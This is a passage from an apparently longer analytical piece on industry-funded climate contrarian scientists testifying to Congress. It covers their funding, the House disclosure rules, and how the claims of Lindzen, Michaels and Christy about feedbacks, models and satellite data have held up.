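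In 1991 Western Fuels and several electric utilities set up the Information Council for the Environment (ICE). *Distorting the Debate*, a campaigners' dossier from the mid-1990s, reproduces many of ICE's papers, including the best-known line, the aim to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". ICE's surveys had found that people trusted technical experts most and industry spokesmen much less, so the planners wanted a scientist to speak for them. Michaels and Robert Balling joined ICE's science advisory panel. People who wrote in for information got a letter from Michaels, along with one he and Balling had sent President Bush opposing expensive legislation.

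ICE tried to reach Congress through voters. Its planners looked for test markets that had cheap advertising, got most of their electricity from coal, and were home to a member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee or the Ways and Means Committee. They listed Representative Terry Bruce beside Champaign, Illinois, and Representative Byron Dorgan beside Fargo, North Dakota. They budgeted $510,000 for three markets. The papers do not discuss placing a witness at a hearing.

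They also complicate the common account that Western Fuels created and funded ICE, which Oreskes (2019) gave a House subcommittee in *Examining the Oil Industry's Efforts to Suppress the Truth about Climate Change*. ICE's president came from the Southern Company, a large electric utility, and its vice president came from Western Fuels. The plan was for five utilities to split the cost of the test evenly.

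DeSmog's *Western Fuels Association's Decades Of Dollars For Climate Science Doubt And Denial* (2017) quotes the association's later annual reports. In the 1998 report, managers attributed the previous year's $583,000 loss entirely to their climate advocacy. In the 2000 report, they wrote that Michaels, Balling, Sallie Baliunas and other scientists "working under contract with New Hope Environmental Services", Michaels's consulting firm, were gaining influence on public and political debate. According to Climate Files, the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the association, sent promotional material to every congressional office in 1998. None of these passages gives a payment figure for an individual scientist or mentions a hearing.

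The reports read more like the work of people who believed what they were saying. In 1998 the managers objected even to calling the science behind the catastrophic view uncertain, and wrote, "It simply is wrong." DeSmog argues instead that the reports add to the evidence that Western Fuels knew the science was against it.

The most detailed plan for recruiting scientists came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. Walker (1998) circulated a draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, to a team with members from Exxon, Chevron, the Southern Company and several conservative groups. It proposed finding five "independent scientists" without a long history in the debate and training them to speak to the media. It also proposed a $5 million data centre, staffed at first by people on loan from companies, who would know where individual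 senators and leading climate scientists stood. The staff would recruit up to 20 scientists as advisers and offer members of Congress a "one-stop resource" on climate science. A separate $300,000 would pay for briefings and information kits for Congress, state officials and schools. The plan suggested measuring success partly by how many members of Congress had seen the material.

The draft, a proposal still looking for money, does not mention hearing witnesses or name any scientist to be recruited. William O'Keefe, who was at API at the time, later told Begley that the plan "was never implemented as policy" once the press had exposed it. O'Keefe had an obvious interest in saying so, but the leak would certainly have made it awkward to introduce five new scientists as independent. The draft also contains a complaint that the Kyoto treaty's opponents had "done little" to argue from scientific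 uncertainty and had relied on cost. This is odd given the GCC's record, but it at least suggests that some people in the industry thought the earlier campaigns against the science had achieved very little.

### Payments to individual witnesses

Michaels's funding is the best documented. Western Fuels called Michaels, Balling, Richard Lindzen and Keith Idso as experts at a 1995 hearing held by Minnesota regulators on the environmental cost of coal-fired power. Barbara Freese, an assistant attorney general, questioned Michaels under oath about who funded the research. According to Climate Files' *1995 Patrick Michaels Expert Testimony for WFA Case*, Michaels named Western Fuels, the Edison Electric Institute (the utilities' trade association) and a German energy company whose name he could not give. Begley reports that Michaels acknowledged receiving more than $165,000 from industry in total.

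A larger single contribution came in February 2006, when a Colorado utility, the Intermountain Rural Electric Association, gave $100,000 to Michaels and New Hope. Its general manager, Stanley Lewandowski, described the payment to other electric cooperatives in a leaked memo, which Bob Burton quotes in PR Watch. Michaels had told Western business leaders the year before that he was running out of money, according to HeraldNet's *Coal burners backing global-warming skeptic*. Lewandowski's appeal brought total donations and pledges to at least $150,000.

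Three years later Michaels testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the Republicans' invitation. The CV he submitted listed $4.2 million in funding and attributed 3 percent of it to industry, according to Mother Jones' *Waxman Seeks Details on Skeptic's Income* (2011). That comes to about $126,000, less than he had acknowledged in 1995 alone. The list left out New Hope, Intermountain and another utility, Tri-State. In 2010, when CNN asked what share of his work the petroleum industry funded, Michaels answered, "I don't know. Forty percent? I don't know," as The Hill reported. In January 2011 Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to its chair that Michaels might have misled members. Michaels may have meant to list only his own research grants, not his firm's income, but members could not have known that from the CV.

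The sums documented for Lindzen are much smaller. SourceWatch's *Talk:Richard S. Lindzen* reproduces a statement from April 2007 in which Lindzen said industry had never supported his research. He acknowledged two lecture fees from oil and coal firms about 17 years earlier, a couple of days as an expert witness for Western Fuels in Minnesota, and $300 from Western Fuels towards the cost of testifying to a Senate committee. CLEAR, a project of the Environmental Working Group, lists "various consulting fees at $2,500 per day". A couple of days at that rate would come to about $5,000, so the two accounts may well be compatible.

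In 2018, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit by San Francisco and Oakland against oil companies asked Lindzen and other scientists who had offered their views to say who funded them. Lindzen listed $25,000 a year from the Cato Institute since 2013 and about $30,000 from the coal company Peabody for testimony in another Minnesota proceeding. These additional payments came after he testified to Congress in the 1990s, so they cannot explain what he said there.

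The case of Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, involves much larger sums. In February 2015 The New York Times reported, from documents Greenpeace had obtained through public records requests, that Soon had accepted more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade. The funders included ExxonMobil, the Southern Company and a Koch family foundation. At least eleven of his papers since 2008 had not disclosed such support. In correspondence with his funders, Soon called both his papers and testimony he had prepared for Congress "deliverables". The money went through his employer, so it was not all personal income, and Soon said financial gain had never motivated his research.

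Soon nevertheless testified rarely. Johnson (2010), in *Dr. Judith Curry Joins Tiny Stable Of GOP Climate Witnesses*, lists the hearings at which contrarians had appeared, including eight for Michaels since 1989 but only one for Soon, in the Senate in July 2003. Soon was there to challenge a study that had found recent warming unprecedented in a thousand years. Begley reports that API had put $53,000 towards the research behind that challenge.

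John Christy says he has never taken industry money for his research, which federal agencies and the state of Alabama have supported. None of the payment records above names him as a recipient.

### Four kinds of witness

Members of Congress have had to judge four kinds of witness. Industry employees are the easiest to judge because the witness list names their employer. Scientists paid by industry, such as Michaels and Soon, usually appeared under the name of a university or research institute, so members could not learn about the payments from the scientists' titles.

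Fellows of think tanks with industry donors are harder to classify, because the money goes to the institution. McCright and Dunlap counted nine testimonies by fellows of the Cato, Marshall and Hoover institutions between 1990 and 1997, six of them after Republicans took control of Congress. Another think tank held press conferences for members of Congress in 1997, with Balling at the one for the House and Baliunas at the one for the Senate. A fellow may not know who the donors are. Michaels testified in Minnesota that he knew "absolutely nothing of Cato's funding" and received no pay from it.

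The remaining group consists of dissenters with no known industry money. Christy has testified the most often of them. Roger Pielke Jr. has also said he never had fossil fuel funding.

People can belong to more than one group or move between groups. Baliunas chaired the Marshall Institute's science advisory board and also worked under contract with Michaels's firm. Lindzen was an industry-funded witness in 1991, though the funding was only $300 and a few fees. By his own account, he had no industry money when he testified in 1997 and 2001.

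### What witnesses have to disclose

Since 1997 the House's "Truth in Testimony" rule has required witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and list their federal grants and contracts. The House added payments from foreign governments in 2015. In 2021 it began asking whether the witness is a "fiduciary" (a term that includes directors, officers and advisers) of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The current version, readopted in 2025, covers grants and payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. Committees must post the disclosures online a day before the hearing where practicable, and no later than a day after it.

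| Connection | What the 1997 rule required | What the rule has required since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research grant | Amount and source | Amount and source |
| Payment from a foreign government | Nothing | Amount and country |
| Seat on an energy company's board | Nothing | The position, but not the pay |
| Consulting fee from an energy company | Nothing | Nothing, unless the witness counts as an adviser |
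| Research grant from an energy company | Nothing | Nothing |
| Corporate donations to the witness's think tank | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule is a reasonable check on witnesses who ask Congress for public money while receiving it, but for climate hearings it has covered the wrong funders. A scientist must report a NASA grant but need not report one from a coal company. Michaels did not have to list any private funder in 2009, so Waxman's complaint concerned information that Michaels had volunteered. Under such a rule, a witness who omits all private funding is less open to that kind of complaint than one who gives a partial list.

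Hill Heat, a climate advocacy site, also complained in 2015 that committees applied the rule unevenly, requiring pages of extra disclosures from non-profit witnesses but not from corporate ones.

The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, though its committees can ask for their own disclosures. Western Fuels paid Lindzen's expenses for a Senate hearing, and Soon presented API-funded research at another in 2003. A House rule would not have applied to either case, even if it had covered corporate money.

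### The Grijalva letters

Days after the reports about Soon, Representative Raúl Grijalva, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, wrote to seven universities about academics who had testified. The academics were Balling, Christy, Lindzen, Pielke, Judith Curry, the climatologist David Legates and the historian Steven Hayward. Grijalva asked for each university's disclosure policy, the academic's sources of outside funding, and drafts and communications about the testimony. As a member of the minority, he could not compel anyone to hand them over.

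The seven shared a record of testifying as Republican witnesses, although Pielke had told Johnson in 2010 that Democrats had invited him at least once. Grijalva had no evidence that each of the seven had hidden a payment.

Scientific societies objected, including some whose members mostly disagreed with the seven. The American Meteorological Society warned that singling out researchers for their views sent "a chilling message to all academic researchers". The American Geophysical Union also criticised the letters. Academics expect the drafts and blunt comments they exchange to stay private, and a mainstream scientist could easily imagine a Republican chair making the same request.

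Within about a week, Grijalva told National Journal that asking for the communications had been an "overreach" and that the funding was what mattered, but he did not withdraw the request for the communications. Pielke, who said he had already moved his academic work away from climate because of earlier attacks, became a standard example of political pressure on researchers. The letters are not known to have exposed a concealed industry payment to any of the seven. The House did not change its disclosure rule that year, and the version it adopted in 2021 would still not have required Soon to list his grants.

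### Whether the money explains the testimony

Companies may have bought scientists' opinions, or they may have helped scientists who already held those opinions reach more people. A scientist's doubts should appear or grow stronger after the payments begin if companies bought them; otherwise the doubts should come first, and the payments should affect how often and how widely people hear them. The link between lobbying and contrarian witnesses in Nanko and Coan's data fits either explanation.

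Michaels's case suggests that industry money amplified views he already held. He testified in 1989 and wrote a newspaper article that year against "apocalyptic environmentalism". Western Fuels's earliest dated spending on scientific work was for the 1990 symposium, and Michaels joined ICE's panel in 1991. But Western Fuels traced its advocacy back to 1988, and nobody has published its accounts for those first years, so it may have paid him earlier.

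Curry's case shows how easily the timing of payments can mislead. Curry has said that her forecasting company had sold hurricane forecasts to an oil company since 2007, and over the following years she went from defending the IPCC to criticising it. Judged by timing alone, the money appears to have bought her opinion, but Curry argues that the income cannot explain her views because it continued while they changed. An oil company with offshore platforms also has good reason to buy hurricane forecasts, whatever the forecaster thinks of the IPCC.

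The campaign documents are better evidence because they show whom the planners were looking for. Western Fuels "found" scientists who were already sceptical. The API draft called for good relations with scientists "whose research in this field supports our position". In the early 2000s the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to recruit "experts who are sympathetic to your view". Some offers came closer to buying an opinion. According to Begley, an aide told Senator Barbara Boxer in early 2007 that a think tank with ExxonMobil funding had offered scientists $10,000 to write articles undercutting the new IPCC report. Even so, a scientist who thought the IPCC was right would have had little reason to accept.

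On this evidence, most of the paid contrarians probably believed what they told Congress, but funding can still matter a great deal by amplifying their views. Michaels was running short of money in 2005, and the utilities' donations helped keep his work going. Without such support, he would probably have held the same opinions but had less time to develop them and a smaller audience, and a committee chair looking for a dissenter would have had fewer well-prepared people to invite. Witnesses who receive regular funding may also be reluctant to change their minds because they could lose money, and this effect cannot be judged from the date of the first payment.

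Who pays for an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound, as some defenders of these witnesses point out. That is a good reason to answer Soon's papers with evidence rather than a list of donors. But a member who has five minutes with a witness and no training in climatology has to take much of the testimony on trust, so who paid for it is relevant. Funders also influence which arguments a committee hears, even if each is made in good faith.

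Mainstream witnesses have funders too, usually federal agencies. David Ridenour of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, said in 1997 that some scientists "will do anything" to keep their federal grants for warming research. If agencies used grants to enforce a view, they would probably cut off dissenters. Yet the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy supported Lindzen's research, and federal agencies also supported Christy's, through decades of dissent. The objection is stronger against witnesses from environmental groups, or from companies that would profit from a climate law, and a fair disclosure rule would cover their funding too. Lindzen made a related complaint about the $300. He said Congress paid none of a witness's expenses and he could not use grant money for them, which left hearings largely to government employees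 and advocates.

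## What Lindzen, Michaels and Christy told Congress and how it has held up

Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and John Christy made claims to Congress that are specific enough to check, regardless of who funded their work. Lindzen argued that the climate responds only weakly to carbon dioxide. Michaels argued that computer models predict too much warming. Christy argued that satellites have recorded less warming than models predicted or surface thermometers measured.

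### Lindzen on feedbacks

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. Lindzen broadly accepted this, though he usually rounded the figure to 1°C. He disagreed with most climate scientists about feedbacks, which are effects of warming that strengthen or weaken it. Water vapour is a positive feedback because warmer air holds more of it and it is a greenhouse gas. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and researchers were long unsure whether changes in clouds would, on balance, add to warming or reduce it.

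A short formula converts feedbacks into climate sensitivity:

warming = no-feedback warming ÷ (1 − f)

Here f is the extra warming that feedbacks add for each degree of warming. When f is 0.6, the first 1.2°C brings another 0.72°C, which brings another 0.43°C, and so on, for a total of 1.2 ÷ 0.4, or 3.0°C. When f is −0.5, feedbacks cancel part of the warming, and the total is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8°C.

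The formula is more sensitive to f at higher values. Moving f from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers the result by only 0.05°C, while moving it from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the result by 1°C. Lindzen himself gave this as the reason projections of future warming vary so much among models with positive feedbacks. It also means that if f is positive, a small measurement error that makes it too high changes the result more than an equal error that makes it too low.

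At a House hearing in October 1991, Lindzen said he expected better theory and models to show that warming was not much of a problem, according to *Intractable Debate* (Meyer 2006), a study of three climate hearings. In *Global Warming* (Lindzen 2010), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he estimated the feedback factor f at −0.6, with a standard error of 0.3. That gave a climate sensitivity of 0.7°C, with a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 1.1°C.

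He calculated f from satellite measurements of the radiation leaving the Earth. When the sea surface warms for a few months, the planet gives off more heat. If it gives off more than it would without feedbacks, the feedbacks are damping the warming and f is negative, which is what Lindzen found. He then applied the same calculation to 11 climate models driven by observed sea temperatures. In every model f was positive, and he concluded that the models' positive feedbacks were artefacts.

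Climate scientists had already estimated how sensitive each of those models was, so the exercise also tests the method, though Lindzen did not use it that way. These are five of the 11 models, with the satellite result for comparison.

| Source of the data | Sensitivity already estimated (°C) | Sensitivity by Lindzen's method (°C) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHAM5/MPI-OM | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 28.9 |
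| GFDL-CM2.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 15.4 |
| UKMO-HadGEM1 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 to infinity |
| CCSM3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.2 to infinity |
| FGOALS-g1.0 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 2.4 to infinity |
| Satellites | Unknown | 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

The method did badly. It underestimated the sensitivity of two models by more than half and put another's at almost ten times its known value. It gave none of the 11 models a sensitivity as low as the one it gave the real Earth, so the satellites may have picked up something that the models failed to reproduce. But because the method was often wrong by a factor of two when the answer was known, its estimate for the real Earth is weak evidence.

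Climate Science Watch's *House Science Committee* (2010) recorded two replies. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told the subcommittee that water vapour supplies the additional warming. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, commented online during the hearing that Lindzen was being "very selective" about observations. He thought the wider evidence put climate sensitivity above 2°C and probably below 4.5°C.

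Later evidence has gone against Lindzen. The IPCC's 2021 likely range of 2.5 to 4°C corresponds to an f of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and the same report concluded with high confidence that clouds on balance add to warming. No IPCC report has given a likely range that extends as low as 0.7°C.

The warming so far is a simpler check. By the IPCC's 2021 figures, the net heating effect of human activity in 2019 was about 70 percent of what a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce. With Lindzen's sensitivity of 0.7°C, that would raise temperatures by about 0.5°C, even after the oceans had finished warming. The surface had already warmed by about 1.1°C. Lindzen had complained that modellers used the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution) as an arbitrary adjustment to make their numbers fit. Without that cooling, the heating effect would be about equal to that of a doubling,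 but his sensitivity would still give only 0.7°C of warming.

Lindzen could reply that the rest of the warming is natural. He told the subcommittee that global temperature always varies by about this much without needing an outside cause. The fingerprinting studies that the IPCC relies on are the main evidence against this.

His claims about how much remained unknown were better supported. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments, quotes a team of experts who examined one of his speeches. They agreed that he was right to draw attention to the uncertainty about clouds, but thought it wrong to infer that "we know nothing about these feedbacks".

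### Michaels and Hansen's three scenarios

Michaels based his case on the models' track record. He told a House subcommittee in November 1995 that estimates of future warming had been shrinking, and that the models and reality "were converging", according to AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995). Meyer sees a contradiction in this testimony, because Michaels dismissed the models as flawed yet cited their newer results to support his own low estimate.

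Michaels made the argument most famously in July 1998, at a hearing of the House Committee on Small Business about the Kyoto Protocol. In his written testimony, which the Cato Institute (1998) published, he wrote that the model James Hansen had presented to Congress ten years earlier had predicted a rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997. Surface thermometers showed a rise of 0.11°C, while weather balloons showed a fall of 0.36°C and satellites a fall of 0.24°C. He called the forecast "an astounding failure".

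Hansen had published three projections, each with a different assumption about future greenhouse gases. According to RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, the gases' heating effect grew exponentially in scenario A, grew by roughly the same amount each year in scenario B, and stopped growing after 2000 in scenario C. Michaels's 0.45°C came from scenario A, the highest, and the text of his testimony does not mention the other two. Hansen later accused him of erasing B and C from the graph and pretending that A was the prediction, and asked whether this was "treading close to scientific fraud".

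Michaels defended himself by saying that he had used the scenario Hansen called "business-as-usual", as quoted in Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1*. Hansen did use that label for scenario A in his 1988 testimony, but his scientific paper called scenario B "more plausible", according to *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008) on Climate Audit, a blog often critical of mainstream climate research. Someone who had read only the testimony could reasonably have taken A for the forecast, but Michaels listed the paper among his references.

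He gave a second defence in a reply to the columnist Paul Krugman, reproduced in the blog post *Pat Michaels* (2010). He said he had wanted to show that common assumptions about climate change, such as exponential growth in greenhouse gases, can fail within a few years. He did testify that the gases were building up more slowly than expected. But if so, scenario A was a poor test of the model, because a model can be right about how much warming a given amount of gas causes even if its users misjudge the amount. Michaels told the committee that the models were probably wrong about both the amount of gas and the warming it would cause.

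A fair test uses the scenario whose greenhouse gases came closest to what happened. For 1988 to 1998 that was scenario C, according to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, mainly because the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, had cut emissions of CFCs (industrial chemicals that are also greenhouse gases). Over the period to 2010, scenario B was closest, though its heating effect was still about 16 percent too high.

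Nine years is also too short for this kind of comparison. *Pat Michaels* calculates that starting from 1987 instead of 1988 raises the observed warming to 0.18°C. Scenario A would then be about 150 percent too high, rather than Michaels's 300 percent. Michaels testified in 1998, which turned out to be the warmest year measured up to then.

Hansen's projections have done well over a longer period. Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *30 years after Hansen’s testimony*, judged that they had "stood up remarkably well". Schmidt had worked under Hansen and so was not neutral, but others have reached similar conclusions about old projections in general. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the team corrected for errors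 in the assumed greenhouse gas levels and other outside influences.

Michaels did have a smaller point about Hansen's 1988 model. Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, well above today's best estimate of 3°C, and even its scenario B projected more warming than has occurred.

Michaels also offered a forecast in 1998. He said the IPCC's central estimate of warming by 2100 had fallen from 3.2°C in 1990 to 2.0°C in 1995, and argued that further corrections brought it down to 1.0°C. Spread evenly over the century, these estimates come to roughly 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1°C per decade. The surface has since warmed by 0.2°C per decade or slightly more. So far, the IPCC's 1995 estimate, which Michaels wanted to halve, has been the most accurate, while its 1990 estimate has been too high and his too low by similar margins.

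Michaels (2010) later made a milder claim in *Testimony of Patrick J. Michaels to the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment*, arguing that greenhouse warming was running "clearly below the mean" of the IPCC's forecasts.

### The satellite record and its corrections

In 1998 Michaels described the satellites as "our only truly global measure" of temperature. He used the record produced by John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. It starts in late 1978 and, as of 1998, showed slight cooling.

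Satellites infer air temperature from the microwaves that oxygen molecules give off, whose strength depends on how warm the oxygen is. Gavin Schmidt's *Comparing models to the satellite datasets* (2016) explains that researchers can estimate the average temperature of different thick layers of air by choosing different microwave bands and viewing angles. To get a climate record, they then have to join data from a series of satellites, each with its own calibration errors and drifting orbit.

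Christy and Spencer's best-known series covered the lower troposphere, the bottom few kilometres of the atmosphere. They took four times the temperature from the steeper views and subtracted three times the temperature from the more slanted views. This removes much of the signal from higher up but also magnifies small errors.

In August 1998, about two weeks after Michaels testified, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel reported one such error in the satellite temperature record. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere had lowered the satellites by about 1.2 kilometres a year on average, which changed their viewing angles. This added a false warming of 0.052°C per decade to the slanted views and 0.008°C to the steeper ones. Because the record was calculated as four times the steeper measurement minus three times the slanted one, the combined result was a false cooling of about 0.12°C per decade.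 Removing it changed the trend for 1979 to 1995 from −0.05 to +0.07°C per decade.

Christy agreed that "the effect is real", according to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*, but said he had found three other factors that offset it and left a cooling of 0.01°C per decade. Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research called it "totally ridiculous" that Christy should find another correction that happened to compensate.

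One of Christy and Spencer's 1998 adjustments, which dealt with the time of day of satellite measurements, was wrong, but nobody showed this for seven years. A satellite that first passes overhead at 2 p.m. may drift until it passes at 6 or 8 p.m., according to climatechange.ie's *Major correction to satellite data shows 140% faster warming since 1998*. The normal cooling between afternoon and evening then looks like a change in the climate. Total warming since 1979 was only about 0.6°C, so even a modest error of this kind can obscure it.

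In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz, who produced a rival record at the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found that Christy and Spencer had applied their correction for this drift wrongly. Fixing the error raised the Alabama trend from 0.086 to 0.12°C per decade, according to Gavin Schmidt's *Et Tu LT?* (2005). The RSS trend was 0.19°C. Christy and Spencer acknowledged the error in *Science* that November and pointed out that the new figure was within the 0.05°C margin they had given for the old one. RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005) notes that the mistake, probably a simple sign error, dated from Christy and Spencer's response to Wentz and Schabel, and that Christy had used the faulty data in Senate testimony to question the models.

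Errors like these are common in difficult measurements, and Christy's group corrected theirs once others had identified them. Christy (2007) credits Mears and Wentz with finding the second error. In the meantime, from at least 1998 to 2005, members of Congress heard that the best global thermometer showed little or no warming, and much of that result came from mistakes in processing the data.

### Christy's chart of models against satellites

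After these corrections, nobody could use the satellite data to argue that the atmosphere was not warming. Christy argued instead that it was warming much more slowly than models predicted. He made this case at four hearings between May 2015 and March 2017 (dates from his CV, Christy 2021).

The central exhibit was a chart of air temperature between the surface and 50,000 feet since 1979. *Testimony of John R. Christy* (Christy, 2016), given to the House Science Committee that February, includes a version with a steep red line for the average of 102 model runs and two much flatter lines for satellite and weather balloon measurements. Christy told the committee that the models had warmed this layer about 2.5 times too fast, and that Congress should not base policy on "demonstrably deficient" projections.

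Schmidt objected to four choices behind the chart. He accepted Christy's model data, so his complaints were about presentation and about what was missing.

The first criticism concerned the baseline, the level from which each line's rise is measured. Researchers usually set the lines to the same average over a period of ten years or more. Christy fitted a straight trend line to each series and started every trend line at zero in 1979. Schmidt calculated that this put the models 0.14°C higher on average in 2015 than a ten-year baseline would, and made their spread 10 percent wider. Christy replied in the testimony that runners in a race must all start from the same place if we want to see who is fastest.

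Schmidt also found that Christy had smoothed the last few years of the observations differently from the models, which slightly widened the gap. The remaining objections were that the chart did not show how much individual model runs differ or how uncertain the satellite measurements are.

The choice of baseline changes how the chart looks but not the trends, as Schmidt acknowledged, and Christy's claim was about trends. The chart's omission of uncertainty is a much better objection. On Schmidt's figures for 1979 to 2015, the models showed warming of 0.210°C per decade, the RSS satellite record 0.129°C and Christy's own record 0.072°C. The models therefore warmed either 1.6 or 2.9 times as fast as the satellite record, depending on which group had processed the data. A member of Congress would not have learned from the chart that the two groups disagreed.

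Comparing observations with an average of 102 runs is also a problem because averaging cancels out most of the models' random ups and downs, such as the timing of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). The Earth's single history includes them. A better test is whether the observed trend falls within the spread of the individual runs, which Schmidt plotted as a histogram. The satellite trends still fell towards the low end, and Climate Audit's *Schmidt’s Histogram Diagram Doesn’t Refute Christy* (2016) took the histogram as support for Christy.

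The size of the gap was also unstable. Christy (2017) updated the comparison thirteen months later in *Testimony of John R. Christy* and added reanalyses, which combine many kinds of observations with a weather model.

| Trend, 1979 to 2016 (°C per decade) | Whole world | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Average of model runs | 0.216 | 0.274 |
| Satellites | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| Balloons | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Reanalyses | 0.123 | 0.104 |
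| Average of observations | 0.117 | 0.113 |

The models' trend is 1.8 times the average observed trend for the world and 2.4 times for the tropics. In 2016 Christy gave these ratios as 2.5 and about 3. The difference is probably due to an additional, very warm year of data and a revised RSS record.

In October 2016, between the two hearings, the climate scientist Benjamin Santer and colleagues published an estimate that the models warmed 1.7 times too fast. Spencer (2016), in *New Santer et al. Paper on Satellites vs. Models*, accused them of using lesser-known satellite data and ignoring the balloons. He also mocked the result ("Wow. Stop the presses.") because it still showed that the models were too warm. Although the methods differed, the figure Christy gave in his next testimony was closer to Santer's than to the one Christy had given earlier.

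Mainstream researchers therefore accept part of Christy's argument. dana1981 (2017), a Skeptical Science writer and harsh critic of the chart, granted that it contained "a nugget of truth", because the atmosphere had warmed more slowly since about 2000 than the models projected. They disagree with Christy mainly about the reason. Christy said the "most obvious answer" was that the models are too sensitive to greenhouse gases. Schmidt thought it more likely that the modellers had used slightly wrong figures for solar and volcanic activity after 2000, and that chance variation in El Niño had added to the gap. He also considered a small overestimate of climate sensitivity plausible, but saw no reason yet to prefer that explanation. The question is still partly open. A new version of the NOAA satellite record, published in 2023, shows slower warming than the previous version and is closer to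 Christy's record.

Lindzen had drawn a different conclusion from a similar mismatch. In 2010 he told the House subcommittee that the models must be right to show extra warming high above the tropics, because this warming follows from basic physics. He thought the measurements were wrong, at the surface or higher up. A member who heard both witnesses might have thought they were making the same point, but they could not both be right about the tropics.

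dana1981 (2015), in *Congress manufactures doubt and denial in climate change hearing*, raised the further objection that nobody lives in the middle of the troposphere, and that models have matched temperatures well at the surface. Christy answered in 2017 that a surface comparison is not a valid test because modellers adjust their models to fit surface temperatures. That is a reasonable concern when a model reproduces the past. It cannot explain why a projection published in 1988 did fairly well over the following three decades.

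### Accepting some warming and disputing the rest

All three witnesses accepted at some point that carbon dioxide warms the planet. At a 2010 hearing, Lindzen called it "trivially true" that humans contribute to warming, and Climate Science Watch observed that none of the Republican witnesses that day questioned it. *Learning from the Climate Hearing* (dana1981, 2011) reports that every climate scientist at a House hearing in March 2011, including Christy, agreed that human emissions were contributing to climate change. Even in 1995, no witness argued that the climate would stay the same, according to AIP.

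They then disputed how large the warming would be, whether it would do harm, or whether reducing it was worth the cost. Michaels used all three arguments in his 1998 testimony. He put future warming at about half the IPCC's estimate, and said warming was happening mostly in the coldest winter air of Siberia and northwestern North America, where it could do little damage. He also cited a calculation by the climate scientist Tom Wigley that the Kyoto Protocol would make the world only 0.07°C cooler in 2050, which Michaels called "no benefit at an enormous cost".

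Wigley was a mainstream scientist, and the calculation was sound given its assumptions. But Kyoto was meant as a first step, and the same argument can be made against almost any single measure. Christy made it in May 2015, when he told a House committee that emissions from any one federal project would have a negligible effect on the climate. dana1981 compared this to saying that one bucket of motor oil does no harm to a river.

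This way of arguing is hard to rebut by citing scientific consensus, because witnesses on both sides agree that humans are warming the planet. A member can bring out their disagreement by asking how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Lindzen's answer was 0.7°C, and the IPCC's is 3°C. The three arguments are also independent, so a mainstream witness who wins the argument about the size of the warming still has to address harm and cost.

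Christy sometimes disputed the cause of the warming as well as its size. In his 2017 testimony he presented a statistical model that used only natural influences, such as El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and said it could explain the temperature trend since 1979 without any extra greenhouse gases. One of its inputs was a running total of an El Niño index, which had risen roughly in step with temperature. Two quantities that both rise for decades will match fairly well whether or not one causes the other, so the match is weak evidence that the warming was natural.

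### The Department of Energy report of 2025

Christy also asked Congress in 2017 to fund "Red Teams" of scientists who would challenge the official assessments. Eight years later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright set up a similar group of five: Christy, Spencer, Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick, who had done the statistical test of the models for Christy's 2017 testimony. The Department of Energy released their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July 2025.

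The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They also thought that warming might do less economic damage than is commonly believed, that aggressive policies to limit it could do more harm than good, and that American emissions cuts would have a direct effect on the global climate too small to detect.

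On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and cited the report in support. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a review of over 400 pages in early September. They found that the five authors had repeatedly selected convenient evidence and misrepresented published research. Two weeks later, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in their own assessment that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

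The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued over how Wright set up the group. A federal law on advisory committees requires balanced membership and open meetings. Wright dissolved the group in September 2025, but the case continued, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken that law.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, in February 2026, and health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. The agency based its final decision on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to address global climate change by regulating vehicle emissions. It said it was not relying on the five authors' report.

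## What happens when opposing experts share a panel

Lindzen, Michaels and Christy usually testified alongside scientists who disagreed with them. Members had a few hours at most to work out whom to believe.

### 1991: agreement on more research

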